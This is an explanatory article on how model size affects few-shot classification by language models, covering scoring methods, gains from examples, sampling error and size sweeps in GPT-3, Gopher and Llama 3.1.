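# Few-shot classification and model size: accuracy, calibration and example selection from one billion to several hundred billion parameters

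## What few-shot classification is and what a comparison of sizes measures

Few-shot classification uses a language model to sort inputs into a fixed set of labels. The user writes a prompt (the text that the model receives) containing a few inputs with their correct labels, followed by a new input without one. The model continues the text with a label for the new input. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay the same. Fine-tuning, the older approach, changes the weights and typically takes thousands of labelled inputs per task.

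Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, defined the few-shot setting in the form now in use and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-3, typically with 10 to 100 labelled inputs in the prompt. Each labelled input is an example, also called a "demonstration" or "exemplar". Zero-shot classification is the same task with an instruction but no examples, and in-context learning is the general term for a model's use of examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues compared models of eight sizes. Researchers have argued since about how size affects few-shot classification, partly because "scaling" can refer to at least three different measurements.

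### From prompt to prediction

This invented prompt asks for the sentiment of a film review, in a format close to one that Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave to GPT-3:

```
Classify each film review as Positive or Negative.

Review: The plot goes nowhere.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: A warm and very funny script.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: I would happily sit through it again.
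Sentiment:
```

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose that after the last "Sentiment:" the model assigns 0.42 to "Positive" and 0.18 to "Negative", with the other 0.40 spread over thousands of tokens that are not labels. One way to get a prediction is to ignore those other tokens and take the more probable label word, here "Positive". Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022), in *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, write this rule as argmax P(y | s + x), where s is the part of the prompt with the examples, x is the new input and y runs over the label words only. The two probabilities become 0.70 and 0.30 when rescaled to sum to one, and the 0.70 can serve as the model's confidence. Calibration is how well this confidence agrees with how often the model is right, and it is distinct from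 accuracy.

Labels with several tokens complicate the rule. A label's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and each token can only lower the sum, so "Science and technology" is at a disadvantage to "Sports". *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual corrections. An evaluator can divide the sum by the label's length in tokens or bytes, or subtract the label's log-probability after a placeholder such as "Answer:". The choice of scoring method can change the predicted label.

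The alternative is to let the model generate text and search that text for a label. Evaluators often have to do this because many commercial services do not reveal the probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, ranks answers by probability for models with public weights and uses generated text for closed ones. Evaluators also score generated text when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, found that such reasoning typically adds only one to three points on text classification for the larger models.

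Parsing can also introduce errors. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, sorted news articles into four topics with five models. With five examples in the prompt, their first parser found no label in 76% of the outputs of Llama 3.3 70B, and the model scored 0.256 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rewritten parser cut the failures to 2% and raised the score to 0.785, a larger difference than most changes of model would make. They attribute the failures to labels buried in long sentences, but this does not fit the code they print, in which the first parser already accepts a label anywhere in the output. Their limit of 20 tokens per output should also have cut off the long sentence they quote before it reached the label. The cause is therefore unclear, and their scores for this model call for some caution.

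The scoring method matters when comparing models of different sizes because it affects models differently. Biderman and colleagues consider label probabilities better suited to small models and to models not trained to follow instructions, and generated text closer to how people use models. They also scored the same models on the same science questions, first by the probability of the full answer text and then by the probability of the answer's letter. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 38.0% with answer texts and 26.6% with letters, while Mistral-7B scored 50.1% and 72.4%. The smaller model therefore led by 12 points with answer texts and by 46 with letters.

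### Parameter counts, families and kinds of training

Size in this literature means parameter count, the number of learned weights. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so they have both a total and an active count. Models also differ in training data, architecture and later training, so a difference in results between a small model and a large one may not be due to size.

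To limit differences other than size, researchers usually compare models within one family. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) uses "family" to mean models from one provider that typically share features such as their training method but differ in others, such as parameter count. GPT-3 is an unusually well-controlled case because Brown and colleagues trained all eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with the same basic architecture and on 300 billion tokens each. Training is less uniform in more recent families. Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, of which the smaller ones got part of their later training from the outputs of the larger ones, so the training of the finished models also varies with size.

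The confusion is much worse when the models compared come from different families. In *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark of zero-shot text classification, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scores in the mid-0.40s and Qwen3-4B scores 0.65. A gap of about 0.2 between models of nearly equal size is large enough to hide a sizeable effect of scale or be mistaken for one.

A model of any size can be a base model, trained only to predict text, or an instruction-tuned model, which has had further training in following instructions. Given an instruction and no examples, a base model may well continue with another review instead of a label. Examples show it what kind of continuation the user wants. Developers therefore test base models with examples in the prompt. Qwen Team included at least one on 13 of the 15 benchmarks for its base models. Instruction tuning does not guarantee better zero-shot results, though. *Selecting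 Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) ranks 40 models by how well they identify a user's intent from a message. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B comes fifth with 0.632, ahead of several instruction-tuned models of 7 billion parameters. The leader, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scores 0.660.

Instruction tuning affects the measured benefit of examples, because that benefit is few-shot accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy. If tuning raises zero-shot accuracy by 20 points and few-shot accuracy by 5, the measured benefit shrinks by 15 points, even though the model has improved in both settings.

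### Level, few-shot gain and selection gain

A claim that few-shot classification improves with scale may concern any of these:

- the level of accuracy with a given number of examples;
- the few-shot gain, which is few-shot accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy for the same model and task;
- the selection gain, which is accuracy with chosen examples minus accuracy with randomly drawn ones, at the same number of examples.

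Take two invented models from one family, tested on the same task with four examples.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy, random examples | 76% | 95% |
| Accuracy, chosen examples | 77% | 97% |
| Few-shot gain | 16 points | 5 points |
| Selection gain | 1 point | 2 points |

The large model is more accurate in every row that reports accuracy. It gains less than a third as much as the small model from having examples, but twice as much from having them well chosen. From these results, one could truthfully report that few-shot classification improves with size, that large models need examples less, or that large models make better use of good examples.

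Brown and colleagues found that few-shot accuracy, averaged over 42 benchmarks, rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy, so larger models had both higher few-shot accuracy and a larger gain from examples. They caution that the average is only a rough guide. In Dwivedi and Soni's results, by contrast, the larger model scored higher but did worse with examples than without them. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.91 without examples to 0.78 with eight, while Llama 3.1 8B rose slightly from 0.53 to 0.55. The two models come from different releases and the study used one fixed pool of examples, so the comparison illustrates the difference between a model's score and its gain from examples better than it isolates the effect of size.

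Selection gains depend heavily on how the examples are chosen. With a GPT-2 model of 345 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 59.6% over four tasks with random examples. A learned selection policy, picking from 100 new inputs, reached 71.6%, a selection gain of 12 points. A greedy search that could check every choice against labelled validation data reached 78.0%, a gain of 18.4 points. A comparison of selection gains across model sizes should therefore use the same selection method and the same labelled data for every model.

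### Accuracy, macro F1 and sampling error

Accuracy is the share of test items for which the predicted label is correct. It can be misleadingly high when most items have the same label. If 180 of 200 reviews are positive, a classifier that always answers "Positive" is 90% accurate, even though it doesn't distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

Macro-averaged F1 is often used to address this. For each label, precision (P) is the share of predictions of that label that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of items with that label that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels. The classifier above has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1 on the positive label, so its F1 there is 0.95. Its F1 on the negative label is 0, so its macro F1 is 0.47. Opitz (2024) warns in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation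 Metrics* that some papers use the same name for the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, and that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5.

Any such score comes from a limited sample of test items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p, measured on n independent items, as √(p(1 − p)/n), with a 95% confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side. For p = 0.9 and n = 200, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 2 points, and the interval is about plus or minus 4 points. The formula does not apply to macro F1, so Dwivedi and Soni redrew their 200 test items at random 10,000 times. For one model, which scored 0.886, the resulting interval ran from 0.842 to 0.925, about as wide as the interval in the accuracy example.

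A gain has a wider interval than a single accuracy because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers. If the two come from separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). With 200 items per score, the large model in the invented example has a few-shot gain of 5 points, plus or minus 5.1, which is compatible with no gain. Testing both prompts on the same items narrows the interval, because an item that is hard with one prompt is usually hard with the other. Miller's formula for paired scores subtracts 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × r from the sum under the root, where r is the correlation between the scores. With r = 0.5, the interval is plus or minus 3.7 points, so the gain is distinguishable from zero.

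A claim about how a gain changes with model size compares two gains, each the difference between two accuracies, so it depends on four accuracies. Distinguishing the invented selection gains of 1 and 2 points with 95% confidence would take about 17,000 test items per score without pairing, or about half as many with pairing and a correlation of 0.5. Many studies use a few hundred. Dwivedi and Soni acknowledge that even a single gain can be hard to detect. One of their models improved by 0.052 with eight examples, but they could not distinguish this difference from chance, and they estimate that detecting improvements of about this size would take at least 700 items.

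Few-shot accuracy also depends on which examples the researcher happens to draw, a second source of sampling error that adding test items does not reduce. Zhang and colleagues drew five random sets of four examples for a film-review task. GPT-2 averaged 61.7% with a standard deviation of 14.4 points across the sets, while a larger model, GPT-3 Babbage, averaged 92.2% with a standard deviation of 2.7. With five draws, the average for GPT-2 has a standard error of 14.4/√5, or 6.4 points, from the choice of examples alone. Zhao and colleagues kept the same examples but changed their order, and the accuracy of a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters went from 54% to 93%. A few-shot gain measured with a single set of examples in a single order may therefore reflect that prompt more than the model.

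### The ceiling effect

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a model already at 95% can gain at most 5 points from examples or from a better choice of them, while a model at 60% can gain up to 40. Large models tend to start higher, so their gains in points can be smaller even if they use examples just as well as small models do. Measuring the share of errors removed partly corrects for this. In the invented example, random examples remove 16 of the small model's 40 points of error (40%) and 5 of the large model's 10 (50%), so the large model benefits more by this measure.

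*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports a ceiling effect in models that take images as well as text. Most models with 30 billion parameters or more already exceed 95% zero-shot accuracy at naming colours and shapes in realistic images, so examples can add only a few points. But a ceiling does not explain every small gain. On a harder set of tasks with realistic images, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 86.9% without examples, and its accuracy was still below 100% with 16 examples.

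Low starting scores can also make gains misleading. A small model that cannot do a two-label task and guesses will score about 50% with or without examples, so its few-shot gain is about zero. A model that can do the task but doesn't give its answer in the expected form can score very low without examples and then improve sharply with the first one. Dwivedi and Soni give this explanation for Llama 3.1 8B, whose score rose from 0.53 to 0.86 with a single example.

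## Size sweeps within one model family

The cleanest evidence on size comes from developers who trained one family of models at several sizes and tested every model on the same few-shot tasks. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's Llama 3.1, which goes up to 405 billion.

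The absolute scores of GPT-3 and Gopher are outdated. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% with 280 billion parameters, while Llama 3.1 scores 66.7% with 8 billion. But how scores change with size within each family is still informative.

### GPT-3 on five classification tasks

Five of the eight GPT-3 models have more than a billion parameters. Brown and colleagues tested all eight on these tasks, among many others:

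- BoolQ: answer a yes-or-no question about a passage.
- RTE: decide whether one text implies another.
- CB: decide whether a text implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither.
- WiC: decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.
- ANLI: make the same three-way decision as in CB, on items designed to fool earlier models. It has three rounds, and the scores in the table are for the third.

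Random guessing gets about 50% on BoolQ, RTE and WiC, which have two labels, and about 33% on CB and ANLI, which have three. The few-shot prompts had 32 examples, or 50 for ANLI. Brown and colleagues drew a new random set of examples for each test item, which removes much of the noise that a single fixed set would add.

| Task and setting | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
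| BoolQ, zero-shot | 62.4 | 67.1 | 65.4 | 66.2 | 60.5 |
| BoolQ, one example | 63.7 | 68.4 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 76.7 |
| BoolQ, few-shot | 64.1 | 70.3 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 77.5 |
| **BoolQ, few-shot gain** | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 17.0 |
| RTE, zero-shot | 56.0 | 46.6 | 55.2 | 62.8 | 63.5 |
| RTE, one example | 49.5 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 56.3 | 70.4 |
| RTE, few-shot | 50.9 | 56.3 | 49.5 | 60.6 | 72.9 |
| **RTE, few-shot gain** | −5.1 | 9.7 | −5.7 | −2.2 | 9.4 |
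| CB, zero-shot | 19.6 | 19.6 | 28.6 | 19.6 | 46.4 |
| CB, one example | 48.2 | 57.1 | 33.9 | 55.4 | 64.3 |
| CB, few-shot | 69.6 | 67.9 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 82.1 |
| **CB, few-shot gain** | 50.0 | 48.3 | 32.1 | 46.5 | 35.7 |
| WiC, zero-shot | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WiC, one example | 49.2 | 49.4 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 48.6 |
| WiC, few-shot | 53.0 | 51.6 | 53.1 | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| ANLI, zero-shot | 33.4 | 35.3 | 34.8 | 34.4 | 34.5 |
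| ANLI, one example | 33.9 | 34.1 | 33.1 | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| ANLI, few-shot | 36.0 | 32.7 | 33.9 | 34.5 | 40.2 |
| **ANLI, few-shot gain** | 2.6 | −2.6 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 5.7 |

BoolQ is the clearest case of a few-shot gain that widens with size, from 1.7 points over zero-shot at 1.3 billion parameters to 17.0 at 175 billion. Almost all of the widening happens between the two largest models, at 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The 175-billion model scores 7.3 points higher than the 13-billion model with few-shot prompts but 5.7 points lower with zero-shot prompts, so nearly half of the extra gain comes from doing worse without examples. A single example supplies 16.2 of the 17.0 points, which suggests that examples help the largest model mostly by showing what kind of answer the prompt calls for.

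The CB gain is larger at every size, but it shrinks as the models grow, from 50.0 points to 35.7. The zero-shot scores explain this. Four of the five are below the 33% expected from guessing, so the models were not choosing sensibly among the three labels until they saw examples. The CB scores are also imprecise. They are all multiples of 1/56, which implies a test set of 56 items and a 95% interval of about 10 points on either side of the best score. The best-scoring model has an accuracy of 82.1% but a macro F1 of only 57.2, a gap that would arise if it almost never got one of the three labels right.

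The zero-shot scores on WiC can't be used to calculate a few-shot gain. They are exactly zero at every model size, whereas random guessing would get half the items right, which points to a fault in the zero-shot prompt or its scoring. Subtracting them from the few-shot scores would credit the largest model with a gain of 55 points, even though its few-shot accuracy on the official test server was 49.4%, about the level of chance. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the task without success and suggest that GPT-3 is weak at comparing two sentences or snippets, which could also explain its modest RTE and CB scores.

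Accuracy on ANLI stays at chance up to 13 billion parameters. The 175-billion model reaches 40.2% on the third round, which is clearly above chance given the standard deviation of 1.2 points that Brown and colleagues estimate, but only 36.8% and 34.0% on the first two rounds. RTE results are harder to interpret because the gain from adding examples changes sign from one size to the next. The development set has only 277 items, which gives each score an interval of 5 to 6 points on either side, so much of this movement could be sampling error. Brown and colleagues write that only the largest model is convincingly better than random on RTE, but in their table the 13-billion model scores 62.8% without examples, within a point of the largest model's score without examples.

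### When the gain from examples widens

These tasks, apart from ANLI, belong to SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language-understanding tasks. The few-shot gain averaged over all eight is 10.4 points at 1.3 billion parameters and 15.0 at 175 billion, but the zero for WiC and the below-chance zero-shot scores for CB inflate both averages. Without those two tasks, the average gains for the five models, from smallest to largest, are −1.8, 4.4, 1.9, 2.2 and 6.6 points. So on tasks with a sound zero-shot baseline, 32 examples did little for the models up to 13 billion parameters and noticeably more for the largest.

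Gopher shows much the same pattern on other tasks. Rae and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, 817 multiple-choice questions designed so that some people would answer them falsely. With the same prompt format, ten examples changed accuracy as follows:

| Gopher family, TruthfulQA | 1.4B | 7.1B | 280B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 21.7 | 23.0 | 29.5 |
| Ten examples | 22.0 | 22.9 | 43.7 |
| **Few-shot gain** | 0.3 | −0.1 | 14.2 |

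Guessing gets 22.6%, so the two smaller models could not do the task in either setting. Their gains of about zero are therefore weak evidence of how well they use examples.

A second comparison uses four multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, a large collaborative collection of tests, for which Rae and colleagues published zero-shot and five-shot scores. Five examples raised the average score by 3.6 points at 1.4 billion parameters, 3.4 at 7.1 billion and 15.7 at 280 billion. The smaller models did have some ability at these tasks without examples, since the 7.1-billion model averaged 41.5%. Results varied by task. The largest model rose from 57.0% to 80.0% on one about Hindu mythology but fell from 65.9% to 63.6% on one about recognising unanswerable questions.

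The gain from examples does not widen with model size on every task. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a story or a set of instructions, GPT-3's accuracy with 20 examples rises from 54.9% at 1.3 billion parameters to 79.3% at 175 billion, but the gain over zero-shot is at most 0.4 points at all five sizes. Even the largest model gets a fifth of the items wrong, so a ceiling can't be the reason. A more likely explanation is that a base model already continues stories, so examples add little information about the task. If so, how much the gain widens depends on both model size and how much the required answer differs from ordinary text.

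### Steady, sudden and flat improvement in Gopher

The Gopher sweep is the better source on how accuracy changes from task to task because it covers so many tasks. Rae and colleagues compared the 280-billion-parameter model with the best smaller model on 152 tasks. The larger model showed a relative improvement of more than 25% on 79 tasks, a smaller improvement on 57 and none on 16. Some of the largest improvements were in medicine, science, the social sciences and the humanities, and improvements were smaller in mathematics, logic and common sense. Rae and colleagues attribute the modest improvements in common sense largely to smaller models already doing well. The average improvement was smallest in predicting ordinary text, which they attribute to measuring performance there in bits per byte instead of accuracy.

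Their BIG-bench results with five examples include classification tasks of every kind:

| BIG-bench task | 1.4B | 7.1B | 280B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent recognition: what does the user want? | 48.5 | 66.5 | 88.7 |
| Entailed polarity: does the sentence imply that something happened? | 65.7 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Dark humour detection | 48.1 | 59.7 | 83.1 |
| Figure-of-speech detection | 9.1 | 12.7 | 52.7 |
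| SNARKS: which of two statements is sarcastic? | 50.0 | 48.9 | 48.3 |
| Hyperbaton: which sentence has its adjectives in the right order? | 50.5 | 50.1 | 51.7 |

Intent recognition improves most steadily, rising at each of the six sizes from a start of 17.6% with 44 million parameters. Figure-of-speech detection has the largest relative improvement of all 152 tasks, 314%. The paper's text gives 16.8% for the 7.1-billion-parameter model on this task and its appendix gives 12.7%, but only the appendix figure is consistent with a 314% improvement. The two tasks at the bottom of the table stay at chance at every size, even though SNARKS and dark humour detection seem to call for similar abilities.

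The apparent jump in figure-of-speech detection may have been gradual, because Gopher has no model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, a factor of 39. The 40-point rise across that gap averages 25 points for each tenfold increase in size, about the rate at which intent recognition improved between 1.4 and 7.1 billion. A smooth climb that began just above 7.1 billion would produce the same three scores as a sudden leap at 200 billion. The test is also small. Its scores are multiples of 1/55, so the two larger models got 7 and 29 items right. That difference is well beyond sampling error, but some others in the same results are not. On a reading comprehension task from a graduate admissions exam, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 27.3%, a difference of 5 questions out of 22.

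The effect of model size can vary within a single dataset, depending on which labels are compared and what the prompt contains. In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, models classify claims as supported, refuted or impossible to judge from the available information. Rae and colleagues gave the models 15 examples, five per label. When the prompt contained only the claim, three-way accuracy rose with every increase in size, to 50% at 280 billion parameters. Most of the improvement came from distinguishing supported claims from refuted ones, which the largest model did with 78% accuracy. Accuracy at distinguishing refuted claims from unjudgeable ones stopped improving at about a billion parameters. When the prompt also contained the evidence, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well as an older system trained for the task, and increasing the size from 7.1 to 280 billion parameters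 improved accuracy only slightly.

Rae and colleagues interpret this as a sign that larger models store more facts but are no better at detecting which facts they lack. That fits the results well, since size helped most when the model had to supply the facts itself. However, the FEVER scores are not purely few-shot, because the team fed the label probabilities into a logistic regression, a small classifier trained on further labelled data, rather than taking the most probable label.

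Rae and colleagues tested few-shot classification on a more everyday task, detecting toxic comments. They asked models of different sizes for a yes or no on 10,000 online comments, with equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples in the prompt. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The smaller models scored no better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The 280-billion-parameter model reached about 0.76 with 20 examples, still well below classifiers trained for the job. Because the measure depends only on how the comments are ranked, a general bias towards one label would not lower it and cannot alone explain the smaller models' failure.

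### Points gained per tenfold increase in size

Sweeps use different sizes, so a common unit helps in comparing them. If accuracy goes from A₁ to A₂ as the parameter count goes from N₁ to N₂, the points gained per tenfold increase are

(A₂ − A₁) / log₁₀(N₂/N₁).

Intent recognition accuracy rises by 22.2 points between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters. Dividing by log₁₀(280/7.1), which is 1.60, gives 13.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Accuracy has less room to rise as it nears 100%, so the table below also gives the share of errors that a tenfold increase removes. That share is 1 − (E₂/E₁)^(1/log₁₀(N₂/N₁)), where E₁ and N₁ are the smaller model's error rate and parameter count, and E₂ and N₂ are the larger model's.

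*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives scores for the more recent Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, most of them with 95% intervals. The benchmarks are multiple-choice questions, which resemble classification except that the answer options change from question to question, although letters such as A to D can serve as fixed labels. The paper gives one score per model and benchmark, so the results are evidence of how accurate the models are, but not of how much few-shot examples improve their accuracy.

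| Task | Family and sizes | Accuracy | Points per tenfold, lower and upper step | Errors removed per tenfold, lower and upper step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT-3: 1.3B, 13B, 175B | 64.1, 70.2, 77.5 | 6.1, 6.5 | 17%, 22% |
| RTE | GPT-3: 1.3B, 13B, 175B | 50.9, 60.6, 72.9 | 9.7, 10.9 | 20%, 28% |
| Intent recognition | Gopher: 1.4B, 7.1B, 280B | 48.5, 66.5, 88.7 | 25.6, 13.9 | 46%, 49% |
| MMLU | Llama 3.1: 8B, 70B, 405B | 66.7, 79.3, 85.2 | 13.4, 7.7 | 40%, 36% |
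| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | Llama 3.1: 8B, 70B, 405B | 79.7, 92.9, 96.1 | 14.0, 4.2 | 67%, 54% |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama 3.1: 8B, 70B, 405B | 75.0, 84.1, 85.8 | 9.7, 2.2 | 38%, 14% |

Accuracy on BoolQ and RTE, where GPT-3 was far from the ceiling, rose at a roughly constant rate in points. On the other four tasks, the rate fell by about half or more in the upper step. The ceiling explains all of this slowdown for intent recognition, since each tenfold increase in size removed nearly half of the errors in both steps. It explains almost all of the slowdown for MMLU. On ARC-Challenge, progress slowed somewhat in both points gained and share of errors removed, although the last improvement, 3.2 points, is still larger than sampling error would explain.

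Gains on CommonsenseQA slowed much more than expected from a ceiling at 100%, possibly because some questions have wrong or debatable answers, which would make the real ceiling lower. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes commonsense benchmarks as "likely saturated" when comparing the 70-billion model with its predecessor. Sampling error may also contribute. The two largest models differ by 1.7 points, plus or minus about 2.9, so the true rate of improvement could be anywhere from slightly negative to 6 points per tenfold increase in parameters. On Winogrande, another commonsense test, the 405-billion model scored 82.2% and the 70-billion model 83.5%, which is also within the error.

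Gains from model size can slow even when accuracy is far from 100%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the three Llama models scored 37.1%, 53.8% and 61.6%. The gain per tenfold increase in parameters fell from 17.7 to 10.2 points, although the largest model still got more than a third of the questions wrong. With only two steps to compare, it is hard to tell whether the gains really slowed, or whether the largest model scored slightly low or the middle one unusually high.

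### What a single-family sweep leaves open

A size sweep varies more than parameter count. The GPT-3 and Gopher models were each trained on 300 billion tokens, so training the larger ones took far more computation. Rae and colleagues therefore describe their comparison as one of parameters and training compute together. The number of training tokens per parameter also falls with size, from about 230 for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to fewer than two for the largest. There are smaller differences too. Both teams lowered the learning rate for larger models, and Rae and colleagues trained the two largest Gopher models with less precise arithmetic, which they later found had reduced performance somewhat.

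A model's context window, the longest stretch of text it takes in at once, can affect its accuracy. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models of four sizes, from 20 to 750 million parameters. Within each size they varied only the window, keeping the data, number of tokens and starting weights the same. At all four sizes, zero-shot accuracy on SuperGLUE rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens and then declined. They also point to two released families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, whose long-context versions do worse on zero-shot and few-shot tests than the short-context versions. In a family whose window changes with model size, the effects of window and size would be hard to separate. GPT-3 and Gopher avoid this problem, since every model in both families has a window of 2,048 tokens.

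Each sweep also has only one training run per size, so we don't know how much results vary between models of the same size. For example, one-example accuracy on CB is 57.1% at 2.7 billion parameters, 33.9% at 6.7 billion and 55.4% at 13 billion. Even with only 56 test items, sampling error alone probably doesn't explain a dip of more than 20 points. The dip could come from that particular training run or from the prompt, and repeated runs would be needed to find out.

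The gaps between sizes are widest at the top, where the most interesting changes seem to occur. GPT-3 has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Google's PaLM (2022) has three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion), and Llama 3.1 also has three. Any claim about one of these families above 100 billion parameters therefore rests on one or two models, which is a weak basis for extrapolation.

Test questions may also have leaked into the training text. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps, but a bug left some in place, and retraining was too expensive. They found that the remaining overlap had little effect on results for most datasets. Larger models can memorise more, so any leakage would tend to exaggerate the improvement with size.

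The choice of prompt and scoring method may be the most serious problem, because it can change the shape of the curve of accuracy against model size. The GPT-3 and Gopher papers both report few-shot results on RACE-h, a set of four-option reading questions from high-school English exams. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 41.4% at 1.3 billion parameters to 46.8% at 175 billion, or 2.5 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Gopher's rose from 26.0% at 1.4 billion to 30.6% at 7.1 billion and 71.6% at 280 billion, an average of 20 points per tenfold increase.

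GPT-3 and Gopher differ in their training data and also in how they were tested. Brown and colleagues scored the full text of each answer, correcting for how probable that text was in general. Rae and colleagues listed the options in the prompt and scored only the letters. When they tried a method like the one used for GPT-3, their smaller models improved and the largest got worse. At least part of Gopher's steep rise on RACE-h therefore comes from the larger models being better at answering with letters, which the small models could hardly do.

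Most sweeps use a single prompt format per task, so they cannot show how common this is. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* varies the symbols that mark the options on MMLU, the order of the options, the wording of the instruction and the mix of labels among four examples, including a condition where all four have the same label. Scores for all three model sizes changed little, and the 405-billion-parameter model was the most stable. A curve from one prompt is therefore probably more trustworthy for recent models than for GPT-3 and Gopher, at least on a benchmark as widely used as MMLU.

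## Comparisons across model families and in applied work

Most published comparisons of few-shot accuracy mix models from several developers. They commonly plot accuracy against the logarithm of parameter count and fit one line through all the points. The slope of that line combines the effect of size with the effects of other differences between the models, some of which correlate with size or release date.

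### Training text

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) gave DeepMind's Chinchilla 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. A standard approximation for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives about 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, so the two took similar amounts of compute to train. With five examples, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%. A line drawn through these two models alone would show accuracy falling by 12.5 points per tenfold increase in parameters.

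Chinchilla also gains more from few-shot examples than Gopher, which is four times as large. On TruthfulQA, ten examples raised Chinchilla's accuracy from 43.6% to 66.7%, a gain of 23.1 points, compared with 14.2 points for Gopher. The gain grew with size within the Gopher family, but the comparison with Chinchilla shows that parameter count cannot be its only cause.

Training compute, like parameter count, does not reliably rank models from different families by accuracy. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using an estimated quarter of the compute of the largest GPT-3 model. LLaMA-13B still scored higher on MMLU, with 46.9% against GPT-3's 43.9%. Without examples, it led by 0.3 points on HellaSwag and by 17.6 on BoolQ, where it scored 78.1%. The BoolQ lead reflects the lack of examples as much as the difference between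 the models, since GPT-3 reached 77.5% on that task with 32 examples.

### Total, active and undisclosed parameters

A mixture-of-experts model can have far more total parameters than active ones, because in some of its layers a small router sends each token to only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called "experts". Meta's Llama 4 Scout (2025) has 109 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active, and charts often list it as "17B". Llama 4 Maverick also has 17 billion active parameters, but 400 billion in total. Meta reports MMLU-Pro scores of 74.3% for Scout and 80.5% for Maverick, so a chart of active parameters would show two models of the same size with scores 6 points apart. The comparison does not isolate the effect of total parameters, because Meta also trained Scout on nearly twice as many tokens as Maverick.

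Which parameter count to use depends on the purpose. The active count determines the computation per token and the total count determines the memory needed, while the capacity to store facts probably depends more on the total. On a chart of accuracy against model size, plotting Scout at 109 billion parameters instead of 17 billion moves it by 0.8 of a tenfold step. At the rate Llama 3.1 improved on MMLU between 8 and 70 billion parameters, that shift corresponds to about 11 points.

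Many commercial models have no published parameter count. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 models called Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci without giving their sizes. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open language models, ran them on tests from the GPT-3 paper and compared their scores with those the paper reported for models of known size. On HellaSwag, Babbage scored 54.5%, against 54.7% for the paper's 1.3-billion-parameter model, and Davinci scored 78.1%, against 78.9% for the 175-billion model. Curie scored 68.5%, which is closer to the 6.7-billion model (67.4%) than to the 13-billion one (70.9%). EleutherAI concluded that the four models had about 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and called the match suggestive but not ironclad.

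Outsiders' estimates of a model's size from its accuracy are probably about right, but using them to study how accuracy varies with size is circular. When accuracy is plotted against a size estimated this way, the model will tend to fall near the trend line whatever its true size. This problem is smaller when the new task differs from the ones used for the estimate.

Researchers can also estimate a model's size from its price and speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion parameters, partly because Anthropic served it at about 60 tokens per second and charged $15 per million output tokens. This method avoids the circularity, but it relies on guesses about profit margins and about how efficiently the company runs its hardware. Researchers can rank the larger versions of Google's PaLM 2 (2023), called M and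 L, by size, but cannot place them on a numerical axis. Google disclosed that L is significantly smaller than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM but took more compute to train.

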